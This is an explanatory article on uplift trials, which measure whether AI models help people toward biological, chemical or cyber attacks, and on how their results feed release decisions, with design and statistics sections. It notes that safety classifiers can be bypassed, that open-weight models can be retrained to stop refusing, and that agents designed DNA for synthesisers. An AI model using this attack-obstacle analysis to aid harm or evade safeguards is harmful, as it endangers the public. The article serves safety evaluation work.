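# Uplift trials in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and their use in staged AI release

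## What an uplift trial measures, and why release decisions need it

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have an AI model with similar people who do not, to measure how much the model improves performance at a consequential task. The people without the model, called the control arm, usually work with the internet alone. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run these trials mostly in biology, chemistry and computer security, where knowledge useful for medicine or defence can also be used in an attack. Participants in some trials only write a plan or answer questions, while in others they do laboratory work with harmless materials.

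Developers run uplift trials to find out, before releasing a model, whether it would let someone do serious harm that they could not do otherwise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm on that scale or at that cost using existing tools without frontier AI. For example, a model that repeats hazardous information from a textbook adds little for someone who already has the textbook. Most of the difficulty is in judging whether a danger meets this condition.

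### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the improvement that access to an AI model causes in a person's performance, judged against the same kind of person without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

A value of 1 means the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. When the outcome is either success or failure, U is the risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it.

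The ratio should be reported with the underlying success rates. U = 2 whether a model raises success from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, but the first increase adds two successes per hundred people and the second adds forty. If people succeed with the model and nobody in the control arm does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. This seems right in principle, though a small trial can trigger the flag by chance. If one in ten people could do the task unaided, a control arm of ten people would still contain no successes about 35% of the time.

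Uplift can also be negative. In tests before November 2023, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, found some uses in which models could coach a person and troubleshoot better than web search. It also found that models were wrong so often they might make a novice worse at the task.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usage: the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the British institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for changes from one model version to the next. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim of "no uplift" unless they know what the developer compared with what.

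Even in trials with a control arm, the choice of baseline can change the result. OpenAI's threshold for biology refers to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. Other trials use a present-day search engine, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that AI-written text fills more of the web. Control participants may therefore get help from a model without meaning to. Researchers can't give them the internet of 2021, so a trial run today will tend to understate uplift as OpenAI defines it. If the baseline moves with current tools, successive models could also each show a small gain over the tools of the day while the total gain since 2021 grew large.

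### Three kinds of evidence

A model's own test score doesn't measure how much better people do with the model than without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can produce expert-level work with a model without a material gain over public tools. The Amazon-led team had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Specialists rated part of the model-assisted work as expert-level in all four fields, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry, but the gain over public tools met the team's definition of "material" only in the radiological field.

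The team counted a gain only if it was statistically significant, reached a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people began with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Because this definition is strict, the result does not show that the model had no effect. The gap also has ordinary explanations. Much of what the model supplied may already have been easy to find by searching. A novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer, and even good advice removes only some of the obstacles to carrying out a plan. A person working with the model can also do better than the model alone by catching its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials to include a condition in which the model works by itself, to distinguish real joint effort from a person copying the model's answer.

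Tests of the model alone are the easiest to run. The AI Safety Institute asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Evaluators can repeat a test like this on every new model and follow the trend, but it involves no human user. This gap motivated *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks*, a 2026 trial. Models were doing well on biology benchmarks, but it remained unclear whether they helped novices do better than the internet would.

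Developers also hire specialists to probe a model, which is called red-teaming. In one early project, the security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into discrete tasks and scored language models against experts on each one. The specialists concluded that current models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The AI Safety Institute acknowledged that this conclusion rested on expert judgement and that nobody had measured what people could do without a model. Red-teaming is good at finding dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. But Vaccaro and colleagues object that it usually stops once the model gives a harmful answer, so it doesn't show whether anyone could act on that answer.

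A trial with a control arm compares how people perform with and without AI models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the AI Security Institute found non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure as non-experts with the internet alone. This result measures uplift, which a score on a question set cannot do, but readers also need the two groups' success rates to interpret the ratio.

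If participants chose whether to use the model, the keener or more skilled might choose it, and their better results would not show that the model had helped. Random assignment prevents this self-selection, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* holds that deployment decisions require causal evidence rather than correlations. However, a large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, and by then the developer may have a newer model to release.

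The earliest exercise in this field had no control arm. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) divided non-scientists in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into three groups of three to four and gave them an hour to see whether chatbots would help them towards causing a pandemic. Every group had chatbots and could also use search engines, so the exercise cannot separate what the chatbots contributed from what a search would have found. Soice and colleagues describe it in their methods as a "qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous experiment. They nonetheless concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. The exercise usefully showed that chatbots of the time would discuss such matters with beginners, but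 it could not show uplift.

Sceptics replied that chatbots only repeated what a search engine would find. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), from the same month, treated the question as open but argued that models might come to teach better than search because they combine many sources, fit explanations to non-experts, and can raise points the user did not know to ask about. Both positions were reasonable, and the only way to decide between them was to compare people using chatbots with people using search.

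### Novices and experts

Help to novices and help to experts are separate worries, and a trial of one group provides little evidence about the other. Novices have little or no training in the task, and the worry is that many more people will become able to do a known kind of harm. With experts, who have professional or doctoral training relevant to the task, the number of people able to do harm may hardly change, but they may do something worse than before, or something new. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, fears both that AI will lend intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people" and that it will let those who already have expertise cause destruction on a larger scale.

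OpenAI's 2025 thresholds for biology and chemistry roughly follow this division. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process without a person. For cyber-attacks, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly names two risks, lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and greater impact from offensive operations.

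It is unsettled how much weight each worry deserves. Transformer points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few experts seem to want to carry out such an attack, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rarity of attacks is less reassuring about novices. If the public has been protected because few people have both the motive and the skill, then a tool that supplies the skill weakens that protection.

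Each trial sets its own definition of a novice. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college-level course and excluded people who had completed a degree in the subject. They reasoned that total beginners could not act on the advice and that experts' existing skill would inflate the measured effect. The argument about experts fails if the control group also consists of experts, because the comparison then subtracts what they could already do. Gupta and colleagues also give a better reason for excluding experts, which is that most safety policies focus on whether a model newly enables people who previously posed no credible threat. A developer with a threshold for experts, such as OpenAI, still needs a trial that includes them.

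The line between novice and expert is also blurry. One explanation for the failed biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is that its lead scientist, who held a doctorate in virology, misunderstood an elementary point in another branch of microbiology. That would make him close to a novice at that task despite his doctorate. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* uses the case to show where instruction from a model might have mattered. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot trial, recommends that researchers first state whom they are worried about and what that person is trying to do, and base their measure of uplift on that. For a lone actor with few resources, the measure might be whether people can finish the work with limited and second-rate supplies.

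### Refusals, classifiers and the version under test

Developers usually train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a safety classifier, a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Trials often use a version of the model with these safeguards reduced or switched off, which can make the trial look biased.

Refusals make a poor result hard to interpret. If participants with the model do no better than the control arm, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused to share it. The result is reassuring only in the first case, because in the second everything depends on the safeguards holding. Safeguards have often failed. In its early tests, the AI Safety Institute broke some of them immediately with basic methods. Computer Weekly reported that the institute later found every system it tested still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, although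 the time its specialists needed to find one that worked across a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours. So a developer has grounds to measure the model's underlying ability first, and then judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

A trial run without safeguards may overstate the help an ordinary user will get from the public product, while one run with them may understate what a persistent attacker will get. Gupta and colleagues ask readers not to take their findings as a description of the released model, since Amazon changed it afterwards. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing, so the result without safeguards is the relevant one for these models.

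### From a trial to a release decision

Developers use trial results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their policy requires stronger safeguards or narrower access. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before external release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A developer can then set tiers of access, with a filtered version for the public and fuller use for people or organisations it has vetted. After its radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem, updated its content filter and repeated the test. It released the model more widely only after the result fell below the threshold. Some thresholds don't depend on human uplift. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed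 the model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity because, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it along the way. Thresholds can also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising its policy, so a trial result that fell short of a 2025 threshold may need to be reassessed under the new version.

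## The obstacles between advice and a completed act

Someone who gets good advice from a model still has most of the work to do. They also need knowledge, materials, equipment, tacit skill, access to a target, and reliable execution. A trial may cover only one or two of these six obstacles, so readers need to know which ones it left out. In biology and chemistry, a person has to do physical work that a chatbot can only describe. In cybersecurity, nearly every step happens on a computer, so a model with suitable tools can sometimes do the step itself.

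### Knowledge, materials and equipment

One obstacle is knowing what to do and in what order. In biology, this includes knowing the properties of an organism and how scientists work with it. In chemistry, it includes knowing which reactions yield a compound and what can go wrong, and in cybersecurity, how a system works and where its flaws are. A model can help by combining scattered sources and explaining them at the user's level. Evaluators can test the model's knowledge with question sets. To test how much people gain from using the model, they can run a planning trial, in which participants write a plan but don't carry it out.

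Some of the relevant knowledge may not exist yet. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) writes that identifying a pathogen that would reliably cause an epidemic is hard even for experts. A test of established facts would not measure a model's ability to help identify one.

The materials an actor has to obtain are biological samples and DNA in biology, ingredients in chemistry, and software and login details in cybersecurity. Suppliers and governments restrict some of them. A model might help an actor work out what they need, or design it for them. Specialists can score those designs without anyone making anything dangerous.

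RAND, in *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), tested whether AI agents, models that use tools and act over several steps, could design DNA for a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA. The researchers gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a simulated interface to the machine and asked for designs for a harmless fluorescent marker gene and a single gene segment of an influenza virus. Every model produced coherent designs in some attempts. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a University of Virginia summary, models released before GPT-5 consistently made a small error that would have stopped the pieces from assembling. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including expert review.

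The project also included a laboratory test of the marker gene. Scientists made a version designed by an agent running on OpenAI's o3, one of the older models, and put it into bacteria. The gene worked, and the colonies glowed green. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes.

Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every influenza request, so the good results for those two presumably come from the marker gene. The researchers made no serious attempt to bypass the refusals, so they caution against treating them as effective protection. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show uplift. It also does not cover how an actor would get the machine and its supplies.

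Equipment means laboratory instruments in biology, reaction vessels and protective gear in chemistry, and computers and network connections in cybersecurity. It is probably the weakest obstacle in cybersecurity, because anyone can rent computing power. A model might help someone choose or operate equipment. *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks for AI agents, tests part of this by having agents write code to run robots that handle liquids. Specialised software is also equipment. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that seven agents could make a first use of biological design software, which is some way short of designing something useful with it. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare how well people operate unfamiliar equipment with and without a model.

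### Tacit skill

Tacit skill is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. A biologist may notice that a culture looks wrong, a chemist may sense that a reaction is getting out of control, and a security specialist may know which of many leads to follow. A model might coach a beginner or suggest why a step failed. Written questions about failed experiments can test whether its suggestions are good, but only a laboratory trial or a practical cyber exercise can test whether the beginner then does the work correctly.

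In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak describe three kinds of tacit skill. The first is expert judgement that could be written down but rarely is, the second is bodily skill such as muscle memory, and the third belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together. Of these, a model seems best placed to supply the judgement. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses bodily skill, arguing that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship and not from reading.

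The dispute over how much this obstacle protects the public predates chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* listed the idea that the growth of amateur biology could equip terrorists as one of the "myths" of its field. Scholars of past weapons programmes still tend to think tacit skill is decisive. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley relies on the example of the Soviet anthrax and smallpox weapons. A Russian institute designed both and sent detailed instructions and samples to the production plants, but the plants' staff could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. The plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, took five years to produce anthrax. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to the site took three additional years of experiments.

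She concludes that even error-free instructions from a model would not give a novice the skill to use them, and that a novice could not tell when a model's instructions were wrong. She also argues that no individual has all the skill a programme needs, since some of it belongs to teams and to how an organisation works. Building that skill is even harder in covert programmes, because secrecy hinders learning.

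The Soviet cases are strong evidence that written instructions can fail even when professionals follow them, but weaker evidence about what a small group could do with a model. The Soviet plants were producing weapons for a state, and a small group might attempt something less demanding. Unlike someone with only a written protocol, the group could also ask the model for help when a step fails, though the model's answer may be wrong.

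Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND take the opposite view. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they argue that tacit skill breaks down into separate abilities, and that a model may be able to put guidance on each into words. Their main example is the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik, who had no real scientific training but learned from the internet how to do difficult chemical work and build a bomb. They claim his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations scientists use with animal viruses. His success shows that an untrained person can do such work, but not how many others tried and failed. Breivik also succeeded without AI, so his case is better evidence that the need for tacit skill is a weak obstacle than that models would help much.

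Jia and colleagues make a more careful case in SecureBio's essay, objecting that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that learning manual techniques takes days with supervision and weeks without it, and that learning to carry out a whole procedure or recognise common failures takes weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but say the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. To show how common those skills are, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the US in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year.

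The two sides partly agree, and the estimate of months to years for adapting a procedure fits what happened at Stepnogorsk. They disagree mainly about whether a harmful act requires such adaptation. The figures for degrees and competitions don't settle this. They show that many people learn basic techniques, usually with teachers and proper laboratories, but not that basic techniques are enough. SecureBio is right that inexperience alone is a poor safeguard. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the Active Site laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices with models and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed a harmless set of tasks, so inexperience stopped most of them but not all.

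### Access to a target and reliable execution

In biology and chemistry, access to a target means reaching the people or place an attacker intends to harm without being stopped. In cybersecurity, it means getting a first foothold in a network. A model might help with planning and logistics, or with finding a flaw in a computer system. Security specialists could compare plans people write with and without a model. For cyber-attacks, evaluators can use a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack and defence, but only if the exercise includes getting in. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use results from a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. They note that every run starts from a fixed entry path, so a good score is evidence of what a model can do once inside a network but doesn't show whether it could break in.

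Reliable execution means that every part works, in the right order, when the attacker needs it to. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the American and Soviet biological programmes both had problems with contamination and with agents that failed at intermediate stages. In chemistry, the cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. David Manheim, who studies such risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where or how to release it. Transformer's article says the attack could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, if the cult had carried out its original plan. In cybersecurity, an intruder may have to complete dozens of steps without breaking anything or alerting the defenders.

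A model might help by catching mistakes between stages or, in cybersecurity, by carrying out a long series of steps itself. Only an end-to-end exercise with harmless substitutes or a simulated network would test this properly. There is little evidence on this in biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood than the laboratory side. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that no study had assessed whether AI could help sustain production of a biological agent.

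| Obstacle | How a model might lower it | Test that could detect this |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Combines and explains sources | Question sets; planning trials |
| Materials | Specifies or designs what a person needs | Design tasks scored by specialists |
| Equipment | Helps choose or operate it | Agent tasks; supervised use of unfamiliar equipment |
| Tacit skill | Coaches and troubleshoots | Laboratory trials; practical cyber exercises |
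| Access to a target | Helps with planning; finds a way into a network | Scored plans; cyber ranges that include getting in |
| Reliable execution | Catches errors; runs long digital tasks | End-to-end exercises with harmless substitutes |

### Multiplying the obstacles

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) offer a simple model of how obstacles combine. An actor has to pass each of N steps between forming an intention and causing a biological event. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists the usual stages as an intention, an idea, biological data, a live agent, testing, and release. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, each actor has a "power", roughly their skill and resources. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle, and is close to one for strong actors. Power is distributed among actors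 according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

If the steps are independent and equally hard, an actor who passes each one with probability p completes all of them with probability

P = p^N

The more steps an act requires, therefore, the more likely it is that any success comes from one of the few strong actors rather than one of the many weak ones. Suppose that 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of passing each step, one strong actor has a 0.9 chance, and everyone tries once. With six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.001 for the weak group and 0.53 for the strong actor. With two steps, the figures are 10 and 0.81. These numbers are invented, but Sandberg and Nelson also conclude that a powerful actor is the likely culprit when there are many steps, and that weaker actors quickly overtake as the number of steps falls.

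Making several steps much easier has nearly the same effect as removing them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to a protein-design model and concludes that the model could ease four of seven steps, though this is a subjective judgement of plausibility, not a measurement.

The six obstacles can be treated in the same way. Suppose a person who intends harm has a 0.3 chance of getting past the knowledge obstacle, 0.5 for materials, 0.6 for equipment, 0.2 for tacit skill, 0.7 for access to a target and 0.3 for reliable execution. These figures are also invented. The chance of completing the act is

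0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4%. If a model raises knowledge from 0.3 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the result triples to about 1.1%. If it also raises tacit skill from 0.2 to 0.4, the result is about 2.3%, six times the starting figure. This is why Righetti wants risk assessments to consider several kinds of help together. Many of the experts he interviewed said that no single technical barrier stops every attempt, and compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes.

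The absolute increase in the chance of success depends on the obstacles that the model leaves in place. If the chance of passing the tacit-skill step were 0.001 instead of 0.2, tripling the chance of passing the knowledge step would still triple the total chance of success, but only from about 2 in 100,000 to about 6 in 100,000. Sandberg and Nelson similarly find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly limits what an actor can do. A trial that tests only knowledge can estimate how much the model multiplies the chance of passing the knowledge step, but it can't show whether the total chance was large enough for that increase to matter.

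### Where multiplication misleads

Multiplying the figures for each step gives the exact overall success rate only if each figure is the chance of passing that step among people who have passed all the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues define their cyber figures this way, but they simplify by using the same figures for attackers of every skill level and ignoring correlation between stages. If evaluators measure each step in a separate group of volunteers and multiply the results, the product can be badly wrong. Suppose one person in ten can pass all six steps and the other nine can't pass any. Each step then has a 10% success rate, and multiplying the six rates gives one in a million, when the true rate is one in ten.

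Correlation can also make uplift look larger than it is. In the same example, suppose a model gets everyone past the knowledge obstacle. The multiplied figure rises tenfold, but the true rate doesn't change, because the nine people who lacked the knowledge still fail at everything else. Obstacles can also affect one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that export controls push covert programmes to buy materials from many sources. Some of these materials may be incompatible, which forces the programmes to run more experiments that expose gaps in their skill.

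People can also try again. If someone has a chance p of passing a step on each independent try, the chance of passing within n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Someone with a 20% chance of getting past the tacit skill obstacle on each try has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five tries. In the worked example, this raises the total from about 0.4% to 1.3%, a bigger gain than from tripling knowledge. The formula probably overstates a beginner's chances, since a beginner may fail for the same reason each time, and every attempt uses materials and risks discovery. But a model that explained each failure could make later tries more likely to succeed, and a trial that allows only one try would miss this. More people may also try if the task looks easier. Righetti's scenario in which AI gives both laboratory and operational help assumes that the share of science and engineering graduates who try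 in a given year doubles.

Finally, a person may buy in what they lack. Anterola and colleagues use a different formula when an attacker has two ways into a network and only needs one to work:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The same applies to skill. If someone has a 0.2 chance of learning a technique and an independent 0.3 chance of finding a helper who already knows it, the chance of getting past that obstacle is 0.44, and the total in the worked example more than doubles to about 0.8%. Hiring one specialist may not be enough if, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, some of the skill exists only in teams. Where help is easy to hire, a trial of people working alone overstates how much a model adds. But a human helper might refuse or go to the police, so someone who could hire help may still prefer a model.

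## How a trial is designed and analysed

Researchers make many choices before a trial begins, such as whether participants work alone or can call on a helper, and some of these choices can hide uplift or make it look larger. Guidance on them has appeared only recently. An appendix to *STREAM (ChemBio)* collects advice from people who have run chemical and biological trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts 33 guidelines from fields with a longer history of such experiments, including medicine and psychology. These guidelines are sensible, but nobody has yet checked whether following them produces better evidence. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about what goes wrong in practice.

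### Recruiting, training and assigning people

Researchers first decide which kind of attacker the participants will represent. They can't recruit would-be attackers, so they look for other people with similar training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial of 153 people by the research group Active Site, defined novices as adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Some organisations find it easiest to recruit their own staff or people with security clearances, but *STREAM* warns that these people may have skills many attackers lack. Experts are scarce and expensive, and it is hard to form two comparable groups of them.

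Real attackers' motivation is harder to imitate than their training. Because they may be determined and persistent, *STREAM* suggests paying participants an hourly wage plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses also give people in the control arm a reason to cheat.

Most of the practitioners consulted for *STREAM* wanted participants in safety trials to know how to use models already or to receive training. A beginner may not realise, for example, that a model can examine a photograph of a failed experiment. But if researchers train only the participants who will use the model, the training may also teach them some biology and inflate the difference between the arms. Active Site avoided this by giving everyone a four-hour introduction, with no examples from the study's tasks, before assigning anyone to an arm. Even so, 40% of the participants in the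 model arm never uploaded an image.

A trial therefore measures the model and its users together. A co-author of the Active Site trial makes this point in an essay for METR, which evaluates AI models, and adds that trials may underestimate what people will achieve with more practice and better tools. In one planning trial, models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

Next, researchers assign people to arms at random. In a small trial, chance can produce unbalanced groups. If six of 20 participants are unusually skilled, an even random split puts at least five of the six in the same arm about 14% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends measuring people's skill and experience with AI beforehand and randomising separately within each level. Active Site randomised separately only for morning and afternoon sessions, to make the best use of laboratory space,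 but its arms turned out similar. An independent statistician made the draw from a public source of random numbers at times registered in advance, so nobody could rerun it to get a preferred result.

Researchers can also assign teams instead of individuals. A team imitates a group plot better, but its members share ideas and mistakes. If 75 people work in 25 teams of three and each team either succeeds or fails, the arm has 25 results. Analysing them as 75 would make the findings look much more precise than they are.

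### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Participants in the control group of an uplift trial can open a chatbot at home, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Active Site gave participants laptops and phones for use only during study hours, and it blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read online forums but couldn't post or message anyone. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Because a survey depends on honesty, some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest letting participants admit to cheating without penalty.

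Uplift is harder to detect when people in the control arm cheat by using the model. Suppose 20% of people succeed without a model and 40% succeed with one. If a quarter of the control arm cheats and benefits as much as the people given the model, the control arm's success rate rises to 25% and the measured gain falls from 20 percentage points to 15. With 75 people per arm, the chance of detecting the gain falls from 77% to 50%.

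Blocking AI features can't reliably remove AI-written articles, and most people no longer use an internet without AI. Researchers who block these features learn what AI adds to older tools, while those who leave them on learn what one more model adds for someone who already has some help from AI.

These designs can produce very different results for the same model. Suppose 10% of people succeed with an AI-free internet, 25% with ordinary search and its built-in AI, and 30% when they also have the new model. The gain is 20 percentage points with the first control arm and 5 with the second. Both figures are correct, but a developer has to use the one that matches its threshold. *STREAM* cites Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources" as a control condition. This specifies a date, but researchers still have to decide which sites and search features to allow. Some researchers interviewed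 by Paskov and colleagues want the field to agree on standard control conditions, which would at least make trials comparable. A trial with three arms could measure both gains, but it would need 50% more people than a trial with two.

### The model and the working conditions

Ideally, the model stays the same throughout a trial. Developers often update commercial models without announcing it, and one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still preparing its experiment. Access to a fixed version would prevent this. Active Site instead let participants use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and added GPT-5 on day 28 of the eight-week study. This is realistic and lets participants check one model's answer against another's. But the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models,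 and a developer deciding whether to release one model needs evidence about that model. The trial also ran without safety classifiers, so it is weak evidence about a product that has them.

A trial can miss an effect if it is too short or too long. In a short session, novices may not have time to act on good advice, while over several weeks the control arm may learn the same things from videos. Active Site held 39 four-hour sessions, allowed unlimited attempts and forbade study at home. According to METR's essay, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Readers need to know such conditions to interpret a result, but a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or wrote a plan.

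### Endpoints and blind grading

An endpoint is an outcome that researchers commit in advance to measuring. Without that commitment, they could measure several outcomes and report the one that looked best. If a model has no effect and researchers test five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to name one primary endpoint and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Active Site registered completion of three core laboratory tasks as its primary endpoint before participants started. It later lowered the pass mark for one task and replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. The researchers made both changes before they learned who was in which arm, so they couldn't have picked them to favour a result, which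 is the usual worry about such changes.

In a planning trial, specialists usually score each plan against a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each. Rubrics can reward partial success, but a model may also raise a weak plan's score by making it read well. To keep the grading fair, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends hiding which arm each plan came from, shuffling the plans and checking that graders agree. Graders may still recognise a chatbot's prose. Several practitioners consulted for *STREAM* objected more fundamentally that planning on paper is a highly dubious stand-in for a real threat.

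Physical measurement avoids some of these problems, because how well a participant writes doesn't affect the test result of a laboratory sample. At Active Site, two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected samples under coded names, and staff tested samples from both arms together. But physical work costs more, and a simple pass mark doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures.

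Researchers can hide from graders which arm a participant was in, but participants know whether they have a model. People with one may try harder because they expect it to help, and people without one may become discouraged or work harder to compensate. An attacker would also know that they were using AI, so Paskov and colleagues leave open whether researchers should treat these expectations as a bias or as part of realistic use.

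The main analysis should normally count everyone in the arm they were assigned to, including people who dropped out or hardly used the model. If struggling participants leave the control arm first, for example, those who remain will make the arm look more able than it was. Active Site's main analysis included 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, and one of its secondary results became statistically significant only when Active Site excluded them.

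### Measuring the size of an effect

Let p₁ be the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it. Researchers compare them in three ways:

Risk difference = p₁ − p₀

Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Odds ratios are common because many statistical models produce them. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the gap grows as success becomes more common. A rise from 40% to 80% has a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 6, so reading the odds ratio as "six times as many successes" overstates the effect threefold.

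A large risk ratio can also come from a tiny base rate. If a model raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk ratio is 10, but the expected number of successes among 1,000 people who try rises only from 0.1 to 1. That increase could still matter a great deal if one success might kill thousands. A trial would almost certainly miss it, though, because with 75 people per arm there is a 92% chance that nobody in either arm succeeds.

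### Power

Power is the chance that a trial will give a statistically significant result if the effect is real. It depends on the number of people, the two success rates, and the false-alarm rate that researchers accept when there is no effect, which is usually 5%. For two arms of n people each, a standard approximation is

Power ≈ Φ( [ |p₁ − p₀| − z√(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) ] / √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/n ) )

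Here p̄ is the average of the two success rates, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Take an invented trial with 75 people per arm, in which the true success rates are 6% without the model and 18% with it. The true gap is 0.12, and the observed gap must be at least about 0.104 to count as significant. The true gap exceeds that threshold by 0.016, or about 0.31 of a standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap. Φ(0.31) is about 0.62, so the trial has a 62% chance of detecting the tripling in the success rate. In a second trial of the same size, with true rates of 20% and 40%, the chance of detecting the difference is 77%.

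| | 6% against 18% | 20% against 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes among 75 people | 4.5 and 13.5 | 15 and 30 |
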